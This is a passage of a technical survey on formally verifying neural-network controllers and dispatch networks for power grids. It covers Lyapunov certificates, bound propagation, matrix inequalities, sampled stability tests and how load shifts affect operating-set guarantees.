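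For larger systems, let $g(x)$ be the state one step after $x$, computed by running the controller and then the grid equations. A set $S$ is forward invariant if $g(x)$ lies in $S$ for every $x$ in $S$, so that no trajectory can leave it. Suppose that $S$ is forward invariant and contains the equilibrium $x^*$, and that for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1

$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ for other }x\in S,\qquad V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ for all }x\in S .$$

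Then every trajectory that starts in $S$ converges to the equilibrium, so $S$ is part of the region of attraction. With $\kappa=0.1$, for example, $V$ falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

The function $V$ can be a neural network. Training produces only a candidate, so a verifier must then prove that the conditions hold. $S$ is usually a sublevel set, the set of states in a box $B$ where $V$ is below some level $\rho$. If $V$ decreases from every state $x$ in $S$ and the next state $g(x)$ is still in $B$, then $V(g(x))$ is also below $\rho$. The next state is therefore in $S$, which makes $S$ forward invariant.

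α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as operating sets. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition so that it applies to the whole box but demands nothing of states outside the sublevel set. In the form used for other certificates, the margin is

$$h(x)=\max\Big\{V(x)-\rho,\ \min\big[(1-\kappa)V(x)-V(g(x)),\ m(g(x))\big]\Big\},$$

where $m(y)$ is the distance from $y$ to the nearest face of the box and is negative outside it. A state with $V(x)>\rho$ passes through the first term. Requiring $V$ to fall everywhere in the box would usually fail, because some corners may lie outside the true region of attraction.

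The computation graph for this margin contains the controller, the grid equations and two copies of $V$. If the controller acts continuously, the verifier must also bound the gradient of $V$ and prove that trajectories do not leave the box where the sublevel set meets one of its faces. α,β-CROWN bounds the gradient by adding its computation to the graph.

Grids never settle completely because loads keep changing. Li and colleagues give a version of the theorem for a bounded disturbance $w$, which requires

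$$V(g(x,w))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)+\psi(w),\qquad \psi(w)\le\kappa\rho .$$

From any state with $V(x)\le\rho$, the next value is at most $(1-\kappa)\rho+\kappa\rho=\rho$, so the state stays in the set where $V(x)\le\rho$, though it may never reach the equilibrium. If every state in this set has an acceptable frequency, the frequency limit also holds.

### The region around the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, $V(x)$ and $V(g(x))$ are both zero, so the margin is zero and the verifier could keep splitting boxes around that point forever. One remedy is to allow a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and prove only that $V(g(x))<(1-\kappa)V(x)+\varepsilon$. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that $V$ eventually falls to about $\varepsilon/\kappa$, but not that it reaches zero.

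An example in Li and colleagues' tutorial uses $\kappa=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. Whether this tolerance is small depends on the scale of $V$. In the one-generator example, $V=\omega^2$, so these values allow a final deviation of 0.0032 pu, or 0.16 hertz. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, even the controller that oscillates forever would pass the check, because it violates the exact condition by at most $9.2\times10^{-6}$. The certificate would still be correct, because it would guarantee only that the frequency ends up within half a hertz of nominal.

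Another remedy is to leave a small set around the equilibrium, where $V\le c_1$, out of the check. In continuous time, the proof then shows that every trajectory enters this set and stays there. In discrete time, a state can jump out of it in one step, so the verifier must also check that the state lands inside $S$. To prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, engineers can linearise the system there and check its eigenvalues, but this establishes stability only in some neighbourhood, which they would have to show covers the excluded set.

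### Controllers that are stable by construction

One way to apply the one-generator proof is to build the right sign into the neural network. But after a lasting change in load, the frequency settles at a new, nonzero value $\omega^*$. The same argument works with $V=\tfrac12M(\omega-\omega^*)^2$, provided that $u(\omega)-u(\omega^*)$ is zero or has the same sign as $\omega-\omega^*$. Since $\omega^*$ depends on the load, this must hold for every pair of frequencies, so $u$ must be monotone, never decreasing as the frequency rises. Kamal and colleagues describe an earlier reinforcement-learning study that proved monotone control makes the equilibrium locally stable and then constructed a monotone network.

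One way to build such a network for positive deviations is

$$u(\omega)=\sum_k a_k\max(0,\ \omega-b_k),\qquad 0=b_1<b_2<\dots,$$

with a mirrored copy for negative ones. After threshold $b_k$ the slope is $a_1+\dots+a_k$. If the training program stores each of these slopes as the square of a free parameter, the function can never decrease, whatever the training data. A limit on the controller's output only makes the function flat beyond some point, so it doesn't affect the proof. For the sampled controller above, the slopes must also stay below 39.

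The proof extends to any number of generators if the lines have no resistance and the voltages are constant. Each generator then follows

$$\frac{d\delta_i}{dt}=\omega_i,\qquad M_i\frac{d\omega_i}{dt}=P_i-D_i\omega_i-u_i(\omega_i)-\sum_j b_{ij}\sin(\delta_i-\delta_j),$$

where $\delta_i$ is its angle, $P_i$ its power surplus and $b_{ij}$ the strength of the line to generator $j$. The classical energy function adds up kinetic energy and the potential energy stored in the angles:

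$$V=\sum_i\Big(\tfrac12M_i\omega_i^2-P_i\delta_i\Big)-\sum_{\text{lines}}b_{ij}\cos(\delta_i-\delta_j)+\text{constant}.$$

When one differentiates $V$, the line terms cancel, because the energy that leaves one generator through a line arrives at another. What remains is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\sum_i\omega_i\big(D_i\omega_i+u_i(\omega_i)\big),$$

which is never positive if every controller has the right sign. Each controller needs only its own frequency measurement. The result is still local, because a large enough disturbance can push the angles over the edge of the energy well.

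A similar argument works for voltage control on a distribution grid. In a linear approximation, the voltage errors $e$ change with the reactive power $q$ from the inverters as $\Delta e=X\,\Delta q$, where $X$ is a positive definite matrix that depends on the lines. If each inverter reduces its reactive power at the rate $u_i(e_i)$, then $V=\tfrac12e^{\mathsf T}X^{-1}e$ changes at the rate $-\sum_ie_iu_i(e_i)$. Once again, it is enough that each $u_i(e_i)$ has the same sign as $e_i$. If the inverters adjust in steps, each ratio $u_i(e_i)/e_i$ must also stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}(X)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. This limit depends on the lines, so the proof no longer follows from the controller's structure alone.

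These proofs take almost no computation, but they depend on a simplified model of the grid. Line resistance adds terms to $dV/dt$ that do not cancel. Governors, which adjust a generator's mechanical power with a delay, add states that the energy function leaves out. Finding $V$ for more detailed models usually requires a numerical search.

### Quadratic constraints and the microgrid study

Kamal and colleagues carried out such a search for a model with four states: the diesel generator's speed, its mechanical power, its valve position and the wind turbine's rotor speed. The model is linear, so the only nonlinear part of the closed loop is the neural network. Their method replaces each activation function by an inequality. The output $w$ of a ReLU or a hyperbolic tangent always lies between 0 and its input $v$, so

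$$w\,(v-w)\ge0 .$$

With a quadratic Lyapunov function $V(x)=x^{\mathsf T}Px$, it is then enough to find a matrix $P$ and non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ such that

$$V(x^+)-V(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,w_i(v_i-w_i)<0\quad\text{for all }(x,w)\ne0,$$

where $x^+$ is the next state. The sum is never negative for the real network, so $V$ must fall. The left-hand side is quadratic in $x$ and $w$, and the condition becomes a linear matrix inequality that a semidefinite program can solve. The price is that the proof must also hold for every other function that satisfies the same inequalities, including many that behave worse than the actual network.

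The training data came from a linear program that computed the least wind-turbine support needed to keep the frequency within its limit for many different load changes. A linear controller could not imitate these actions across disturbances of different sizes, but a neural network could. Training alternates between fitting the network to the data and solving the semidefinite program, and stops when the trained weights agree with the semidefinite program's solution within a tolerance. The matrix inequality therefore holds exactly for that solution but only approximately for the trained weights. Solving the inequality once more with the trained weights fixed would show whether it holds for them exactly.

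The researchers then simulated a microgrid with 33 nodes, two 2-megawatt diesel generators and three 1-megawatt wind turbines. When load rose by 0.75 megawatts, the frequency fell to about 59.35 hertz without wind support, but only to about 59.5 hertz, the safety limit, with wind support. In a second simulation, two controllers at different buses kept both generators within the safety band without communicating.

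Kamal and colleagues describe this as guaranteed performance, but the matrix inequality proves that the four-state model returns to equilibrium after a disturbance has passed. It does not bound how far the frequency falls before then, so it does not cover the frequency limit. Some trajectories of the same model dipped slightly below that limit because the network did not imitate the program perfectly. The proof also leaves out the interaction between two controllers.

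The proof also omits one component of the simulated controller, a deadband that sets small signals to zero. The researchers added it because the network outputs small non-zero values even when nothing is wrong. The proof could include the deadband, since its output lies between zero and its input and therefore satisfies the same inequality as the activation functions.

### Training for certified robust performance

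*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) measured the drawback of using these inequalities on an inverted pendulum with a torque-limited motor, a standard test problem in control. The system has four states, two for the pendulum and two inside the controller, which also contains eight ReLUs.

They certified a gain bound, under which the pendulum's total squared deviation cannot exceed $100^2$ times the total squared disturbance, plus an allowance for the starting state. They also certified stability when the motor's effect differs from the model by up to 25%. α,β-CROWN works with the exact sine and torque limit, and the researchers use a quadratic constraint only for the unknown part of the motor's behaviour.

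Training searches for the states, disturbances and model errors that most violate the conditions, then adjusts the controller and its Lyapunov-like function to remove the violations. Another term in the loss rewards a larger sublevel set. When the search finds no more violations, the program enlarges the box, using simulations to find how far away the pendulum can start and still recover. α,β-CROWN then searches for the largest sublevel set it can certify. The table shows the certified area in the plane of the pendulum's angle and angular speed, in rad²/s, and the total computing time.

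| Method | Gain bound | Time | Uncertain motor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and function | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Retrained function | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Retrained function and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

For the gain bound, the final region is 78 times as large as the one from matrix inequalities. Most of the improvement comes from the verifier, because α,β-CROWN certified a region 51 times as large before any retraining. Better bounds could add little, since the certified region of 12.5 is close to the 13.1 within which an attack found no counterexample.

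The proof's weak point is that the box around each sublevel set may not contain the whole set, and α,β-CROWN never checks any part left outside. To keep the problem small, Junnarkar and colleagues choose the box by sampling points in the set and adding a small margin. One could instead use a box guaranteed to contain the whole set, because the function is always at least half of its quadratic part, whose sublevel sets are ellipsoids with known dimensions. That box would be larger and take longer to verify.

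On a power grid, the disturbance could be a change in load, and the uncertain motor could be a battery whose response varies with temperature. A gain bound would limit the total frequency deviation over time but not its peak, so a separate proof would be needed to show that the frequency stays within its limit.

### Inverters: a proved core and an estimated extension

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters*, applied a learned Lyapunov function to grid inverters whose software imitates the inertia and damping of a generator. The inverters use conventional control rules, and the only neural network is the Lyapunov function.

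Instead of bound propagation, the researchers check the derivative of $V$ at points on a lattice. If $L_f$ and $L_V$ limit how fast the system's equations and the gradient of $V$ can vary, and no state is further than $\tau$ from a lattice point, they require

$$\frac{dV}{dt}(x_k)<-L_V(1+L_f)\,\tau\quad\text{at every lattice point }x_k .$$

The extra margin is meant to cover the states between lattice points. If the constants are correct, this gives a proof rather than a sampled test. However, the inequality can't hold at lattice points very close to the equilibrium, where the derivative approaches zero, so the proof needs a separate argument there. With 32 points along each axis, the lattice also grows from about a million points for four state variables to 1.1 billion for six.

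Outside the proved core, Liu, Zheng and colleagues use simulation. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty, predicts whether the system recovers from a given state. The program simulates the states with the most uncertain predictions and updates the model. It accepts a state if the estimate minus three standard deviations is at least 0.9. The next table gives the share of a test region that each method covers. For the larger systems, this share is an average over two-dimensional slices.

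| System | States | Quadratic function | Proved core | With extension | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inverter and a large grid | 2 | 2.23% | 13.80% | 44.63% | under 50 |
| Three inverters | 4 | 4.54% | 5.86% | 24.03% | 220 |
| Four inverters | 6 | 1.93% | 4.04% | 17.80% | 220 |

The study calls the whole extended region certified, but the proof covers only the core. The extension depends on the statistical model's assumption that stability varies smoothly between simulated states. The simulations solve the same simplified equations as the proof, so they provide no independent check on the grid model. The study describes them as electromagnetic transient simulations, but those would normally include much faster electrical effects.

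For the single inverter, the classical energy function does better than either. With the published parameters it is

$$V=\tfrac12\omega^2-2x-2.5\cos(x+0.927)+1.5,$$

where $x$ is the deviation of the angle from equilibrium. It falls at the rate $0.1\,\omega^2$, and the edge of the energy well is at $V=0.426$. The states inside the well cover about 60% of the same test region, with a proof and without a single simulation. This doesn't carry over to the larger systems, because their lines have resistance. Those are the cases where a learned function is worth the effort, and there the proved core is only slightly larger on average than the quadratic one. For four inverters it is smaller in 6 of the 15 slices.

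### Stability conditions tested on samples

Proofs for whole grids would be far easier to scale if one function worked for many topologies. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (Han, Xu and Zhang, 2025) presents a learned energy function intended to do this. It sums the outputs of nine small neural networks over the grid, one for each type of bus, line or pair of buses, so the same networks apply to a grid of any size, provided that its lines have no resistance and its generators follow the classical model.

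On small grids, initially with 6 to 15 buses, the researchers checked the function by solving a satisfiability problem to search the entire range of states and parameters for a violation. They name no solver and give no running times for this step. On grids of 50 buses or more, they tested samples instead. They found no violations in the final validation, which included 100 grids with at least 200 buses each and 100 million samples per grid.

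For a single grid, that many samples support the claim, with 95% confidence, that violations occur in fewer than about three cases in 100 million. This is strong statistical evidence for states drawn in the same way. Han and colleagues also consider a rigorous guarantee for medium-sized grids almost assured, given their proofs on small grids and samples on larger ones. However, no theorem extends the small-grid proofs to larger grids, which can contain combinations of angles that never occur in small ones.

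The same study, and the shorter *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* by Han, Xu and Zhang (2026), also give stability conditions for microgrids with droop-controlled inverters, which adjust frequency and voltage in proportion to their power output. Each bus applies a test based on its own settings and the lines connected to it. If every bus passes, the microgrid is classified as stable against small disturbances. The researchers have no proof for any grid size here, so they draw random parameters, compute the eigenvalues of the linearised system, and count how often an unstable system passes. The next table shows the share of "stable" verdicts that were correct in a set of 40,000 samples.

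| Condition | On 4 buses | On 33 buses | On 123 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 4 buses | 100% | 63.1% | 6.98% |
| Trained on 33 buses | 97.3% | 100% | 23.6% |
| Trained on 123 buses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Analytical condition | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A condition trained on four buses is worse than useless on the largest microgrid, where 93% of its "stable" verdicts were wrong. The one trained on 123 buses made no errors on any of the three. It also recognised 15.9% of the stable cases on its own grid, compared with 6.55% for the analytical condition. (Both publications define this column as the share of stable cases missed, but their discussion and training curves fit only the share recognised.)

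The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A condition that recognises 15.9% of stable cases gives at most about 6,400 "stable" verdicts in 40,000 samples, so a run without errors supports at best the claim that fewer than 0.05% of such verdicts are wrong. An earlier validation set contained 40,000 "stable" verdicts and no errors, but the researchers kept retraining until a set passed, in round 412, which makes that result weaker evidence than passing a single fresh test. When they removed one bus from the 123-bus microgrid, counterexamples appeared in 2 of the 42 possible cases.

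Han and colleagues describe a condition that passes these tests as almost certainly correct. The analytical condition is more restrictive, but it follows from a theorem, so its correctness doesn't depend on which parameters are sampled.

### How large the proved systems are

Engineers can also prove that a controller behaves safely for a limited time. Starting from a box of initial states, a reachability tool computes a set that contains every state the system can reach after each step. This method suits frequency control because the deepest dip in frequency comes within seconds of a disturbance. However, each step adds some error, which can build up until the computed set is too large to be useful.

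*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of these tools in a friendly competition for systems with neural network controllers. The competition's 12 benchmarks include pendulums, aircraft, a spacecraft and a car's cruise control, but no power grid. The largest have 12 state variables. One competing tool, CROWN-Reach, uses bound propagation for the controller and a polynomial method for the physical system.

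Results for another tool, CORA, which tracks curved sets instead of linear bounds, show how difficult verification can be. CORA proved in 33 seconds that a 12-state quadrotor reaches its target altitude, but on a four-state spacecraft problem its computed set grew without limit, although simulations looked stable. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, training the controller for robustness cut verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

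| Route | Largest case with a proof | Tested beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN with a learned function | Pendulum and controller, 4 states; planar quadrotor, 6 states | – |
| Lattice check of a learned function | Four inverters, 6 states | Wider region for the same inverters |
| Stability by construction | Any number of buses, without line resistance or governor delay | – |
| Matrix inequalities | One diesel generator and one wind turbine, 4 states | 33-node microgrid, simulated |
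| Neural energy function | Grids of about 15 buses | 200 buses and more, sampled |
| Neural decentralised conditions | None | 4, 33 and 123 buses, sampled |

Bound propagation has certified feedback controllers mainly for small robots and textbook systems. Li and colleagues name power systems as an application, but their tutorial's examples include an oscillator and the quadrotor but no grid, and none of the grid studies in the table uses α,β-CROWN. A first grid certificate from bound propagation looks feasible because Kamal and colleagues' frequency model has four states, as does the pendulum that α,β-CROWN verified in 26 minutes. The verifier could also include the deadband and output limits that the matrix inequality leaves out.

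Transmission grids are much harder to verify. Even in the simplest model, ten generators have 19 states (nine relative angles and ten frequencies), so halving each state's range once gives 524,288 boxes. Line resistance, governors and voltage control would add more states for every generator.

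## The operating set and changes in the inputs

A certificate doesn't depend on how likely each input is, so a shift in the inputs can't invalidate it as long as they stay inside the operating set. It guarantees nothing outside the set. How well a certificate covers changing inputs therefore depends on how large the set is and how often the grid leaves it.

### Input shift and the chance of a violation

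Suppose that a verifier has proved $h(x)>0$ for every $x$ in the operating set $C$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs that the network meets in service. A violation at $x$ means $h(x)\le0$, so $x$ can't be in $C$. Every violation therefore happens outside the set, and the chance of a violation can't exceed the chance of being outside:

$$Q\big(h(x)\le0\big)\ \le\ Q(x\notin C).$$

This holds for any $Q$, even if loads are correlated, change with the seasons or are chosen by an adversary. But it depends on the equations in $h$ describing the real grid, which they may no longer do after a line outage.

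The same reasoning works when the verifier proves only an upper bound on the worst-case violation. For the 118-bus voltage network that Giraud and colleagues trained against the worst case, the bound on the active generation violation was 2.32 pu. A larger violation in the predicted state is possible only if some load is outside its range of 60% to 100% of nominal. Over many dispatch decisions, the chance of at least one such violation is at most the sum of each decision's probability that some load is outside its range, even if these events are related.

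The inequality is often pessimistic. For example, the neural network for the two-bus grid keeps the line within its limit at a load of 1.4 pu, although its certificate only covers loads up to 1.2 pu. But no better bound is possible without information about how the neural network behaves outside $C$, since another one with the same certificate could violate the limit at every input there.

A shift in inputs within the set can still make a network perform worse on average. If load patterns it handles poorly become common, generation costs rise even though every limit holds. A verifier can bound this effect too. For DC dispatch on the 118-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues computed a worst-case extra cost of 1.6% of the cost at full load, compared with 0.2% for the worst sample in their data. The average extra cost can't exceed the worst case, so it is at most 1.6% for any distribution of loads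 within the box.

### Inputs outside the set

A neural network produces an output for any input, and its output for an input outside $C$ may look normal. To find out whether the certificate applies, someone has to check whether the input is in $C$. If $C$ is a box, this takes two comparisons per load.

Running a verifier on each new input does not replace this comparison, because inputs far from the training data can also receive certificates. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues studied certificates that an image classifier's label stays the same within a small distance of a given input. They proved that ReLU classifiers receive such certificates for inputs far enough from the training data. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so the class scores grow linearly far out in almost any direction,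 and the gap between them widens until a small change to the input can no longer reverse their order.

If a security classifier for a power grid labels a very unusual state as secure, that label may be easy to certify. In experiments by Franco and colleagues, verification was worse than standard methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Choosing a box

Most certificates for dispatch networks use a box around nominal load. Venzke's and Giraud's experiments both use 60% to 100% of nominal load, partly to keep the problem feasible. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100% because DC-OPF often had no solution there, which in practice would mean disconnecting customers.

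No certificate can cover all limits over a set that contains a load pattern for which no dispatch satisfies them. Such patterns may be common inside a box. *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning* (2025) warns that, depending on the grid, most of the space from which researchers sample loads may be infeasible for AC-OPF. A positive worst-case violation may then come from the choice of box rather than the neural network.

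*OPF-Learn* (Joswig-Jones, Baker and Zamzam, 2021) describes one way to exclude such loads. The software starts from a convex set that contains all feasible load patterns and draws samples from it. When a sample is infeasible, the software uses a relaxed version of AC-OPF to prove that a whole region around it is infeasible, and removes that region. The method is meant to generate training data, but the remaining set could also serve as an operating set. It would still contain some infeasible patterns, because it remains convex after the cuts and the feasible set generally is not convex.

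### Loads that move together

Boxes also leave out the relationships between loads. *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning* (Li, Drgona and colleagues, 2023) examined one day of half-hourly data from a US utility with about 10,000 loads. Total load stayed within 8% of its daily mean, but individual loads followed very different patterns. Some were constant, while others changed smoothly, oscillated or jumped abruptly. In almost every half-hour, at least one load was at its daily peak.

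If every load can vary between 60% and 100%, so can the total. A box wide enough for the individual loads therefore includes totals that hardly ever occur. A set that combines wide ranges for the individual loads with a narrow range for the total would fit this utility's data better, but one day of data can't show how much the total varies between seasons.

Assuming a correlated probability distribution for the loads does not by itself shrink the operating set. *Learning Optimal Solutions for Extremely Fast AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019) draws loads from a normal distribution with a covariance matrix, truncated at a maximum deviation of 0.7 from a base profile. The covariance makes some combinations unlikely, but every combination within the truncation limits remains possible, so a certificate for all possible inputs would have to cover the full box defined by those limits. Using the correlation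 to shrink the set requires explicitly excluding unlikely combinations and then accounting for the chance that they occur.

Linear inequalities can do this. Venzke and colleagues formulated their method for any polytope, a set defined by linear inequalities, although they tested it only on boxes. For bound propagation, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe how to combine a box with such inequalities. Suppose that the verifier has the linear lower bound $A_0x+c_0$ on the margin, and that total load $\sum_ix_i$ can't exceed $D$. The smallest value of the bound over the restricted set is

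$$\max_{\beta\ge0}\ \min_{\ell\le x\le u}\Big[A_0x+c_0+\beta\Big(\sum_i x_i-D\Big)\Big].$$

As in β-CROWN, the added term is never positive for an allowed input, so any $\beta\ge0$ gives a valid bound. The inner minimum is at a corner of the box. As $\beta$ grows, that corner changes only when a load's coefficient changes sign. Sorting the values of $\beta$ where this happens gives the exact optimum in time roughly proportional to the number of loads.

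Take two loads, each between 0.6 and 1.0 pu, and a lower bound of $1.8-x_1-x_2$ on the margin. Over the whole box the minimum is −0.2 pu, so the proof fails. If total load can't exceed 1.7 pu, then $\beta=1$ gives

$$1.8-x_1-x_2+(x_1+x_2-1.7)=0.1,$$

and the property holds.

Zhou and colleagues also offer a method that needs less computation, which replaces the restricted set with the smallest box that contains it. This would do little for a cap on total load. With 99 equal loads between 60% and 100%, any one load can be at 100% while the others are at 60%, for a total of 60.4% of the maximum, so any cap above that leaves the box unchanged. The exact method needs more computation but is still fast. In one comparison, it took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds. The exact method is part of α,β-CROWN, but the published dispatch certificates do not yet use it for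 limits on total load.

### State regions for controllers

The operating set of a feedback controller is a region of grid states. If the certificate includes a proof that this region is forward invariant, the state can leave it only after a disturbance larger than the proof covers.

The chance of leaving the operating set then depends on how likely an oversized disturbance is at each step and on the number of steps. A controller that measures the frequency every 0.1 seconds takes 864,000 steps a day. If the chance of an oversized disturbance is below about one in 86 million per step, the probabilities add up to less than 1% a day, which limits the chance of leaving the set. This limit holds even when disturbances come in clusters, as they tend to, but it may then greatly overstate the risk.

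### Width and provability

Inputs are less likely to leave a wider operating set, but a wider set is also harder to certify. Venzke and colleagues measured the effect of the set's size on worst-case results by shrinking the input box after training, so that each load ran from $60\%+\delta$ to $100\%-\delta$ of its maximum. With $\delta$ at 8 percentage points, each range shrank from 40 points to 24, and every worst-case figure for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell below 20% of its original value. That means the worst-case violation of generator limits on the 118-bus grid fell from 998 megawatts to below 200.

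Despite this improvement, the narrower certificate would practically never apply if the loads varied independently. A load uniformly distributed over the original range has a 60% chance of being in the narrower one, so the chance that 99 independent loads all fall within it is $0.6^{99}$, or about $10^{-22}$. If all the loads rose and fell in perfect proportion, the certificate would apply 60% of the time.

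Giraud and colleagues repeated the experiment for AC dispatch, using the networks they had trained against the worst case. For the setpoint networks, nearly all the violations approached zero as the box shrank. The largest remainder, for active generation on the 300-bus grid, was 5% of the original violation, or about 0.8 pu. The researchers attribute it mainly to searches that ran out of time. At $\delta=20$ points, only one load pattern is left, so running the network on it would give the exact violation.

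The bounds for the voltage networks stayed large even on tiny input boxes. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear steps that turn voltages into power and current. However, the relaxations of these steps become tighter as their input ranges shrink, so low-reactance lines, which amplify even tiny uncertainties in voltage, may also contribute. Reducing the operating set therefore tightens the bounds much less for voltage networks than for setpoint networks.

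### Training on a wider range

The worst cases that Venzke and colleagues found were at the boundary of the box, where a network has training examples on only one side. Errors for different generators can also add up at the slack generator, which had the worst generator violation in 18 of 35 evaluations. In 24 of the 35, the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to the slack generator's bus.

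Venzke and colleagues conclude that engineers should train a network on a wider range of loads than they intend to certify. The evidence is indirect, because they certified existing networks over smaller boxes and did not train new ones on larger boxes. To keep the same proportions as in the experiment with $\delta=8$ points, a network intended for loads from 60% to 100% would need training data from about 47% to 113%. Extending the range upwards is harder than extending it downwards, because DC-OPF often has no solution for loads above 100%, so there may be no correct dispatch to learn from.

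Studies disagree about how training loads should vary within the range. Li, Drgona and colleagues trained AC dispatch networks for grids of 30 and 57 buses on three kinds of synthetic data. In the first, one random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 scaled all the loads. In the second, each group of loads had its own factor, and in the third, each load had its own. On realistic test data, the networks trained with a single factor violated the limits most, and those trained with a separate factor for each load violated them least.

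*Learning-based AC-OPF Solvers on Realistic Network and Realistic Loads* (2022) reports that independent loads gave worse results than correlated ones. Of its synthetic data sets, the one with correlated normal loads worked best and the one with independent uniform loads worked worst. This doesn't directly conflict with the 2023 comparison, which tested independent loads against perfectly correlated ones, because the 2022 paper used a more realistic correlation pattern. For a certificate over a box, independent loads have the advantage of covering combinations that the verifier will also check.

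### The chance of leaving a box

Suppose that each of the 99 loads on the 118-bus grid is outside its range 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is outside is

$$1-0.999^{99}\approx 9.4\%,$$

or about 826 hours a year. To reduce this to 0.1%, each load would have to stay within its range all but 0.001% of the time.

The chance that at least one load is outside its range depends on how often the loads are outside at the same time. It is 0.1% if they are always outside together and 9.9%, the largest possible value, if no two are ever outside at once. The next table shows the same calculation for larger numbers of inputs. An AC dispatch network for the 118-bus grid has 198 inputs, two per load, and the 793-bus grid has 503 loads.

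| Inputs | All leave together | Independent | Never two at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.1% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| 198 | 0.1% | 18.0% | 19.8% |
| 503 | 0.1% | 39.5% | 50.3% |

Real loads fall between these cases. If the 99 loads follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.75 between every pair, the value in Giraud and colleagues' training data, the chance of leaving the box is about 2%.

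Correlation makes exits rarer, but each one involves more loads on average. The average number of loads outside their ranges is 0.099 in every case, because each load is outside 0.1% of the time. An exit usually involves a single load when loads are independent, but about five on average when the correlation is 0.75. Exits can also cluster in time, so most of the roughly 175 hours a year may fall in one heat wave, when the grid is already under stress.

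These figures are upper bounds on how often a violation can occur, and the actual rate may be much lower. A single load at 101% of its nominal value puts the operating point outside the set, but a network with a comfortable margin would probably still stay within every limit.

### New solar, data-centre and vehicle load

Operators can estimate the chance of an exit from past measurements, but new kinds of load make such estimates unreliable.

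Rooftop solar panels lower the load on the transmission grid. At a bus with a nominal load of 50 megawatts, customers might use 40 megawatts at noon while solar panels supply 30. The remaining load is 10 megawatts, or 20% of nominal, far below a range that starts at 60%. With enough panels, the load becomes negative. *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning* points out that sampling loads by their total can't represent such negative values. Many panels also respond to the same weather, so many buses can fall below their ranges together.

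A data centre can add a large load at a single point. The average load on the 118-bus grid is 43 megawatts, so adding a 300-megawatt data centre at a bus with an average load would raise the neural network's input for that bus to about eight times its usual value. Total load would rise by only 7%, so a check on the total might miss the change. If the bus previously had no load, the neural network has no input for it, and the grid model in the proof also has to change.

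Electric vehicles may make load patterns more similar. If many owners start charging when they get home or when a cheap night tariff begins, loads that used to peak at different hours will peak together. The range of each load might barely change even as combinations near the upper corner of the box become much more common. A certificate for the whole box already covers those combinations, but one that relies on a cap on total load might not.

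Researchers often have little data for planning for such changes. *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies* (2025) notes that most public data sets contain only one nominal load pattern. It treats this pattern as peak demand and scales it down to create cases of low, medium and high activity. This is reasonable for producing test cases, but an operating set built on the same assumption would need to expand once demand exceeded that peak.

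### Accuracy under heavy load

For ML-OPF-Bench, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues trained dispatch networks for the 118-bus grid on typical conditions, then tested them without retraining on more variable loads and on a heavily loaded grid. The table shows the prediction error of their best-ranked AC method and its DC counterpart. The error is the average difference from the solver's active generation, as a share of average generation.

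| Test condition | AC error | DC error | Grid limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, loads vary with a standard deviation of 12% | 0.306% | 0.711% | As in training |
| More variable, standard deviation of 25% | 1.549% | 1.455% | As in training |
| Heavily loaded | 87.063% | 78.020% | Changed |

In the heavily loaded AC tests, the predicted dispatch was unusable. In an average case, the most overloaded line carried more than twice its rated power, and the slack generator exceeded its limit by about 17 pu, or 1,700 megawatts. Networks trained with penalties for violations did no better, because the penalties were based on the limits in the training conditions. The only AC method with low violations used an optimisation solver to correct its answers. It took 600 milliseconds per case, longer than the 433 milliseconds a conventional solver took for the 118-bus grid without a neural network.

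These results don't refute any certificate, because the study tested no certified networks. A network with high prediction error can still meet every limit, even if its dispatch differs greatly from the solver's and costs more. These networks did break limits, but under loads far from their typical training conditions, and a certificate for those conditions would not cover such loads. Only a violation on an input inside the operating set, under the grid model used in the proof, could show that a certificate is wrong.

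The heavily loaded test also changes data that the network does not receive as inputs. *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (2019), the source of the test grid, explains that its designers raised all active loads in proportion until line limits prevented any further increase, then adjusted other data to match, including generator capacities and costs. The cheapest dispatch for the 118-bus grid costs $97,214 an hour in the typical version and $242,240 in the heavily loaded one. A network trained on the typical version has no information about the changes to the generators, so part of the 87% error would remain even if it extrapolated perfectly to higher loads.

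The test with more variable loads is closer to a pure input shift, since the limits stay the same. The AC error grew about fivefold but remained small. Even under this milder change, a certificate could stop covering most inputs. For example, it might cover a box that allows each of the 99 loads to deviate by up to 36% from its mean, which is three standard deviations in typical conditions. If the loads vary independently, at least one is outside the box about 23% of the time. When the standard deviation rises to 25% of the mean, each load is outside 15% of the time, and at least one almost always is.

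### Wrong and late measurements

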